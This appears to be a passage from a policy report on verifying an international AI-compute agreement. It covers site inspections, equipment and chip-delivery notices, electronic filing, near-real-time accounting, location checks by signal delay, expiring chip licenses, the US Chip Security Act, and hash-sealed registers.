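A list doesn't show when a site changes, so someone has to check the sites. Suppose Party A lists 60 sites and has secretly converted three of them. If inspectors visit 12 random sites in a year, they have about a 50% chance of reaching at least one of the three. Electricity data would help them choose which sites to visit. Vega's power use should fall almost to zero when the mining machines leave and rise again when the AI equipment starts. A mine that used to switch off at peak demand and suddenly stops doing so is also worth visiting.

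Inspectors have reason to check ordinary industrial buildings, such as closed factories, before more exotic hiding places such as the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that training a large model on the seabed is technically possible but expensive and slow, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on maintenance. It concluded that ordinary industrial buildings present a lower barrier to concealment than underwater or underground sites, although they may be easier to find than underwater sites once they exist. The paper did not study industrial buildings in the same detail, so this comparison is an informed judgment.

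### Orders for cooling equipment and transformers

Suppliers could report large orders for cooling equipment or transformers. Reports from a few manufacturers and their distributors could cover many sites, and the verification body would not have to rely on each site's owner. The reports might also give early notice, because buyers often have to wait many months for large transformers.

Hospitals, factories and ordinary data centers buy the same equipment, so most reports would have nothing to do with AI, and someone would have to check each one. Buyers may also order equipment before choosing a building. If xAI ordered equipment in May 2024 and selected Memphis in June, a report of the order could not have included the address.

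Some conversions would produce no such report, because a large mine already has its transformers and a mine like Vega already has much of the cooling. A Party could also buy from a supplier in a country outside the agreement. Orders for thousands of high-speed network switches would be a better sign of an AI cluster than orders for coolers, because few other buyers need so many switches in one place. Order reports would work best as a cross-check on the list, for example when a supplier ships 50 MW of cooling equipment to a factory that its owner describes as closed.

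### Notice when chips arrive

The transfer notices cover every declared shipment of chips, wherever it goes, so using them to detect conversions would add no paperwork. The table compares all four methods using Memphis as the test case, with time counted from the start of training.

| Method | Warning at Memphis | Main burden | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of change of use | About 50 to 110 days | Owners outside the AI industry must know the rule | Owners who convert their own buildings |
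| Standing list | Site known in advance, but not the date | A national survey, probably a new law, and visits | Sites below the size limit |
| Orders for equipment | Uncertain | Many reports with no link to AI | Sites that already have the equipment |
| Chip deliveries | About 33 days | None beyond the transfer notices | Chips that nobody registered |

Chip deliveries come last among the signals, but they are the hardest for an honest Party to miss. A change-of-use notice should probably be due 14 days after the first dated document, and in any case at least 60 days before the first chips arrive. The second deadline covers owners who convert their own buildings, and it matches the deadline for the fitting-out report on new sites. At Memphis, it would have fallen on 14 June 2024, 79 days before training began. xAI chose the site that month, so complying would have delayed it by two weeks at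 most.

The standing list would need updating as often as the register, because each conversion may create a new mine somewhere else. American Bitcoin is keeping the machines it removes and can move them to places with cheaper power, according to CNA's *American Bitcoin shares jump on $460 million Hut 8 mining-site deal*. A new mine should be added to the list as soon as it has power.

A data center whose chips have been removed should also go on the list. Its cooling, network and power supply would still be in place, so it would be even easier to fill with chips than a mine. At Memphis, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

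## Electronic filing and near-real-time reporting

A five-day limit for reporting a chip delivery achieves little if the report then takes a week to arrive by diplomatic mail. Party A's stock grows by about 13,000 H100-equivalents in that week. Secure electronic filing removes the delay cheaply. More demanding systems compare the register with measurements every few days, or have the chips report their own identity and location.

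### Filing portals

Governments used to send nuclear declarations to the IAEA by mail, fax and email or deliver them in person, according to Daily Energy Insider's *IAEA announces web-based system for safeguards declarations*. In 2017 the agency launched a website for filing them, which the IAEA's *State Declarations Portal* describes as a two-way channel. Officials log in with two-factor authentication, and end-to-end encryption protects what they send. They can file nuclear accounting reports, Additional Protocol declarations and requests to end safeguards on particular material or exempt it from them.

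By November 2019, 61 state and regional authorities had filed through the portal, according to the IAEA. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, so adoption was far from complete after two years, although one regional authority can file for several countries. A chip agreement could avoid a slow changeover by accepting only electronic filings from the start, because no Party would have an older system to replace. It would need a backup channel for when the portal was down.

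The OPCW also gives its members software for preparing declarations and a secure electronic channel for sending them. Some governments still prefer the diplomatic pouch for classified material. Officials who do not trust the channel with their most sensitive data will avoid it, even if it works well for everything else.

At 100 bytes per chip, Party A's full register would take up about 100 megabytes, so its size is no obstacle to electronic filing.

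A portal can also check a file before accepting it. If Party A listed 1,000 chips at site 7, the software could reject the file if a serial number appeared twice, a chip type did not exist or the site total did not match the list. It could also compare the serial numbers with other Parties' registers and find that Country B still listed 40 of the chips. Officials could correct these mistakes the same afternoon, while the people who packed the chips still remembered the details. The software would not catch a false list that was complete and consistent.

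The portal should record when each government opens a notice, because importing authorities in the drug-precursor system leave some of theirs unread.

### Comparing records with measurements every few days

Electronic filing speeds up a report but does not test it. Nuclear plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder have a method for testing records while the plant is running, called near-real-time accounting. The operator first calculates how much material the plant should contain:

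book value = opening stock + receipts − shipments.

Instruments then measure how much it actually contains, using samples and the level and density of the liquid in each tank. The difference, called material unaccounted for, is rarely zero because no measurement is exact.

Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, with a typical measurement error of 1%. If the operator compares the recorded and measured amounts only once a year, the error is about 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so a yearly comparison could miss a loss of several bombs' worth. If the operator compares them every ten days, about 219 kilograms pass through between comparisons and the typical error is about 2.2 kilograms. A sudden loss of 8 kilograms would then stand out within ten days.

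A slow loss is harder to find. If someone removed 1 kilogram in every ten-day period, each difference would look normal, so inspectors add the differences together. Over 20 periods the loss adds up to 20 kilograms, while random errors partly cancel and add up to only about 10, so the theft would begin to show only after 200 days. An instrument that always reads slightly high or low weakens the test because its errors do not cancel.

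In a data center, the book value would be the running list of serial numbers, and the measurement would be the list of chips that the operator's management software can reach. A computer could compare the two lists every day, and any difference would be a set of chips identified by serial number instead of a quantity with a margin of error.

### Cameras and seals between inspections

The IAEA also installs cameras and electronic seals in nuclear plants. A seal records when someone opens it, and a camera shows who was there. At some plants the equipment sends encrypted data to the agency's offices, and at others inspectors collect the recordings on their next visit. Remote transmission matters because visits are infrequent. According to IAEA (2025), the agency carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024, an average of little more than two each.

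Scher and Thiergart propose similar cameras for data centers, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay in the building after inspectors count them. Governments could start immediately because the method needs no new chip technology, but they would have to let foreign inspectors in.

The cameras could point at doors and loading docks instead of the computers, so they would reveal nothing about the work inside. Ten cameras at each of Party A's sites would make 200. If a camera showed 30 racks leaving site 3 and Party A had filed no departure notice, the verification body could ask about them that day. However, a camera cannot read serial numbers, and one watching a door would not show that someone had swapped one chip for another inside the building.

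### A registry and location checks by signal delay

A registry of chip identifiers would track each chip from manufacture to destruction. No such international registry exists, although chipmakers and data-center operators keep their own records. The simplest identifier is the serial number on the label, which someone could copy. A stronger one is a secret digital key inside the chip. The registry would hold a matching public key, which anyone could use to check that a message came from that chip.

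The key also makes it possible to check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond and has to go there and back, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds can be at most about 200 kilometers away. Using several servers in different directions narrows the area further.

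Network equipment and indirect cable routes add time, so a chip often looks farther away than it is. The test can show that a chip is near a server but cannot prove that it is far from one, because a slow reply may mean either that the chip has moved or only that the network is busy.

Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to a Georgetown University Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, though Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru are closer together than that. It would not distinguish the Stargate campuses at Abilene and in Shackelford County, which are 20 kilometers apart. A location check could show that a chip had left Party A, but the register would still depend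 on transfer notices for moves between neighboring sites.

Scher and Thiergart point out that low accuracy has an advantage. A government that would never publish the coordinates of a military data center might accept chips that reveal only their general location. The main weakness they identify is that someone who extracted a chip's secret key could have other equipment answer in its place, and the verification body would believe that the chip had not moved.

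### NVIDIA's fleet software

The closest thing to a self-reporting register today is Fleet Intelligence, a free service that NVIDIA introduced in 2025 to help customers manage their chips. A small program that the customer installs on each server sends readings such as power use, temperature and errors to an online service. The program cannot change settings, and NVIDIA has published its source code so that customers can see what it collects.

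The service also tests whether a chip is genuine and unaltered. The chip measures its own internal software and signs the result with a built-in certificate. An NVIDIA server then compares the result with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The test runs daily or on demand, and works only on the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Chips from the generation that includes the H100 can send readings but do not support the test.

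NVIDIA described the service as optional when announcing it, and emphasized that its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. The software estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA will also continue to send people to customers' sites after delivery.

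The company has not said when the rule will start, how it will enforce it or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The service's coverage is also small, at just over 100,000 chips. Even if each were worth three H100s, they would make up only about 2% of the world's stock in late 2025.

Fleet Intelligence shows that daily reporting from a large number of chips is practical, but an international agreement could not adopt it unchanged. It sends data to an American company, which China would be unlikely to accept, and it covers only NVIDIA's data-center products. It also collects far more than a register needs, including power readings. A version for an agreement could send only the chip's identifier, a site code and the time. Because the program's source code is public, other governments could inspect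 this reduced version before agreeing to install it.

### Licenses that lapse unless renewed

A more drastic proposal would have each chip run on a license that covers a set amount of computation or period of use. When the license ran out, the chip would stop or slow down. The operator would have to show that the chip was still at its registered location to get a new license, so a missing chip would soon be of little use.

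Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three ways to count a chip's computation, which a license of this kind needs:

- Designers could scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks the license and counts down an allowance. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors, they would take up 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Each block would be physically exposed.
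- A separate processor in a sealed case could supervise everything that enters and leaves the chip. It would be easier to protect, but everything would depend on that one part, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
- Engineers could adapt the performance counters that H100s already have. This would be the cheapest method and the weakest, since the counters exist for finding faults and were never meant to resist tampering.

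Ansari rates this kind of metering as still requiring research and cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four years before enough chips have it. If work began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the sealed processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The first estimate is longer mainly because it includes the time needed for new chips to replace old ones.

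| Method | What exists now | What is missing | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts by inspectors, then cameras | Long use in nuclear plants | Access to data centers | Possible immediately (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Location check by signal delay | NVIDIA's software, on some chips | Keys that a government cannot extract | Accurate to 20 miles at best (cited by Voltgrid News) |
| Sealed processor added to existing chips | Designs | A tested product | Under two years to design and test (Scher and Thiergart) |
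| Metering built into new chips | Counters for finding faults | A working prototype | 5.5 to 8 years in all (cited by Ansari) |

Shorter licenses give more protection. Ten thousand stolen H100s could pass the draft agreement's training limit of 10^24 operations in about 14 hours, so with 30-day licenses they could pass it about 50 times before they stopped. If each license lasted 14 hours, Party A's million chips would need about 1.7 million renewals a day. Computers could handle that number, but a 14-hour failure of the licensing system would shut down every AI data center in the country, including any that served hospitals or the armed forces. Few governments would give a foreign body that power. Expiring licenses would be more acceptable for a small group of chips, such as those a Party rents or lends to a country outside the agreement.

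### The US Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some form of chip tracking by law. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, and a committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB3447*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defense bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cites unnamed people who said that the last senator whose consent was needed approved its inclusion in the final bill on 3 December. Congress had not yet voted on that bill, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

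The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A June draft, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would allow this to be a periodic inspection or stocktaking, a statement from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or a check of a chip's location based on signal delay. The department would have a year to write the rules. It could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, much like the register in a chip agreement.

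The final text may differ, although Eastland's sources described the changes as minimal. The June draft leaves a lot to the department's discretion. The version that the House committee approved in March required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Under the June draft, the rule "may" include that duty. Both versions allow companies a "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism first, but neither specifies a number of days.

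Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the deadline for the first mechanisms grew from 180 days to a year. The critique also argues that "periodic" inspections would let owners move hardware before the inspectors arrive, and that the record of locations should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. The last point is the most relevant to a register, because a record that begins in 2027 would give a verification body an independent list to compare with a Party's first declaration.

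Even a compulsory record would leave out most of the world's AI chips, because the June draft does not cover chips inside the United States. The draft also does not direct the department to require kill switches, devices that disable a chip outside a permitted area, or physical changes to the hardware. The act would therefore promote location software and inspections, but not licenses that expire.

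In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA staff had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Although the staff put nothing in writing, NVIDIA's November announcement supports Foster's account. The announcement does not show whether the software could resist a government trying to defeat it.

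### A thousand silent chips a day

Any system in which chips report automatically has to handle missed reports. Suppose each of Party A's million chips must report once a day, and 0.1% fail to do so on any given day for ordinary reasons, such as a restart, a loose cable or a network fault. If every missed report triggers an alert, the verification body receives 1,000 alerts a day, or 365,000 a year, more than 170 times the yearly number of notices under New START.

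A waiting period removes most of them. Assume that half of the silent chips start reporting again each day and that technicians promptly record those that have failed permanently.

| When an alert is due | Chips on the alert list on a normal day | Delay before one missing chip appears |
|---|---|---|
| First silent day | 1,000 | None |
| Second silent day in a row | 500 | 1 day |
| Fourth | 125 | 3 days |
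| Seventh | about 16 | 6 days |

The result depends on how quickly chips recover. If only a quarter recovered each day, about 180 would still be on the list after a week. The Parties would need a trial of several months to choose the waiting period.

Waiting a week for each silent chip to report would be dangerous if a whole hall disappeared, so the system also needs a limit on how many chips can be silent at each site at once. An average Party A site has 50,000 chips, and about 50 are silent on a normal day. Faults often affect a full rack of 72, so a limit of 60 or 70 would cause frequent false alarms. A limit of 250 would allow for two racks and the usual scattered faults. If a power cut silenced the whole site, the verification body would receive one alert instead of 50,000.

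The site limit alone would still let each of the 20 sites lose about 200 chips without an alert, or 4,000 in total. At peak speed, 4,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about 35 hours. With a national limit of 1,500 silent chips as well, Party A could lose at most about 500 more than usual without an alert that day. Those 500 H100s would need almost 12 days to perform 10^24 operations, and the seven-day rule would list them before then.

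With these three limits, the verification body would look at about 16 chips on a normal day. It would learn of a large loss the same day and a small one within a week. The limits should rise as Party A's stock grows, and the software should also count silent days over a month, so that one brief report does not reset the count. Planned shutdowns need advance notice, and inspectors should be able to visit during a long one, since a shutdown would be a convenient time to remove chips.

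### Sealed entries and the case against a live register

A live register would be a valuable target for spies because it would show where a country's AI chips are and, if it included activity data, when a large training run began. Someone with access to the live system could watch every change, whereas a stolen quarterly file would show only the situation on one day. Encryption and strong logins protect data on the way to the verification body, but not from a dishonest employee there. The best protection is to leave out activity data and keep the key to the site codes in a separate system with different staff.

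A Party could also seal the entries. It would run each line of its register through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work backward from the fingerprint to the text. Because serial numbers are easy to guess, the Party would first add a long random number to each line. It would then combine the fingerprints in pairs and repeat this with the results until a single fingerprint stood for the entire register.

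Party A would send the verification body only that final fingerprint, perhaps every day. When inspectors arrived at site 7, Party A would reveal the entries for that site, and the inspectors could check them against the fingerprint already on file. Party A therefore could not rewrite the list after learning which site the inspectors had chosen. The inspectors could also ask to see the entries for an earlier date, such as 3 February, and check whether a suspicious shipment was listed then. To prove that one entry belonged to a register of a million, Party A would disclose the entry and 20 other fingerprints, because 2^20 is just over a million. A random sample of 300 entries would need at most 6,000 fingerprints.

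If entries were sealed, the verification body could not see that two Parties had listed the same chip, and it would receive no alerts about chips that stopped reporting. A sensible approach would keep site totals unsealed, require unsealed serial numbers and daily reports at large commercial sites, and allow sealed entries at military sites, which would then need more frequent inspections.

Reports can also be false. An operator controls the servers that run the reporting software, and a government has far more resources than a smuggler to attack a chip's security. Ansari argues that absolute protection against a state is unrealistic, so the right standard is tamper-evident hardware, which shows when someone has interfered with it. Inspectors would then choose chips at random, check their seals and compare the chips' responses with the reports on file. Self-reporting would therefore help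 direct inspections, and the agreement should not reduce the number of visits until the hardware has survived independent attempts to break it.

Some governments will refuse constant monitoring whatever its design. Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from January 2016 and stopped in February 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. At about the same time, it began withholding recordings from some IAEA monitoring equipment and offered to release them only if sanctions ended. A government can also refuse to open a sealed entry, since a fingerprint can only prove that the file is unchanged. If a Party refuses to open an entry, the agreement should therefore count every chip in it as missing.

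A Party could switch off a live link, but the verification body would know within a day and could demand a full list of serial numbers within five days. If Parties reported only every 90 days, it might not notice for three months that one had stopped.
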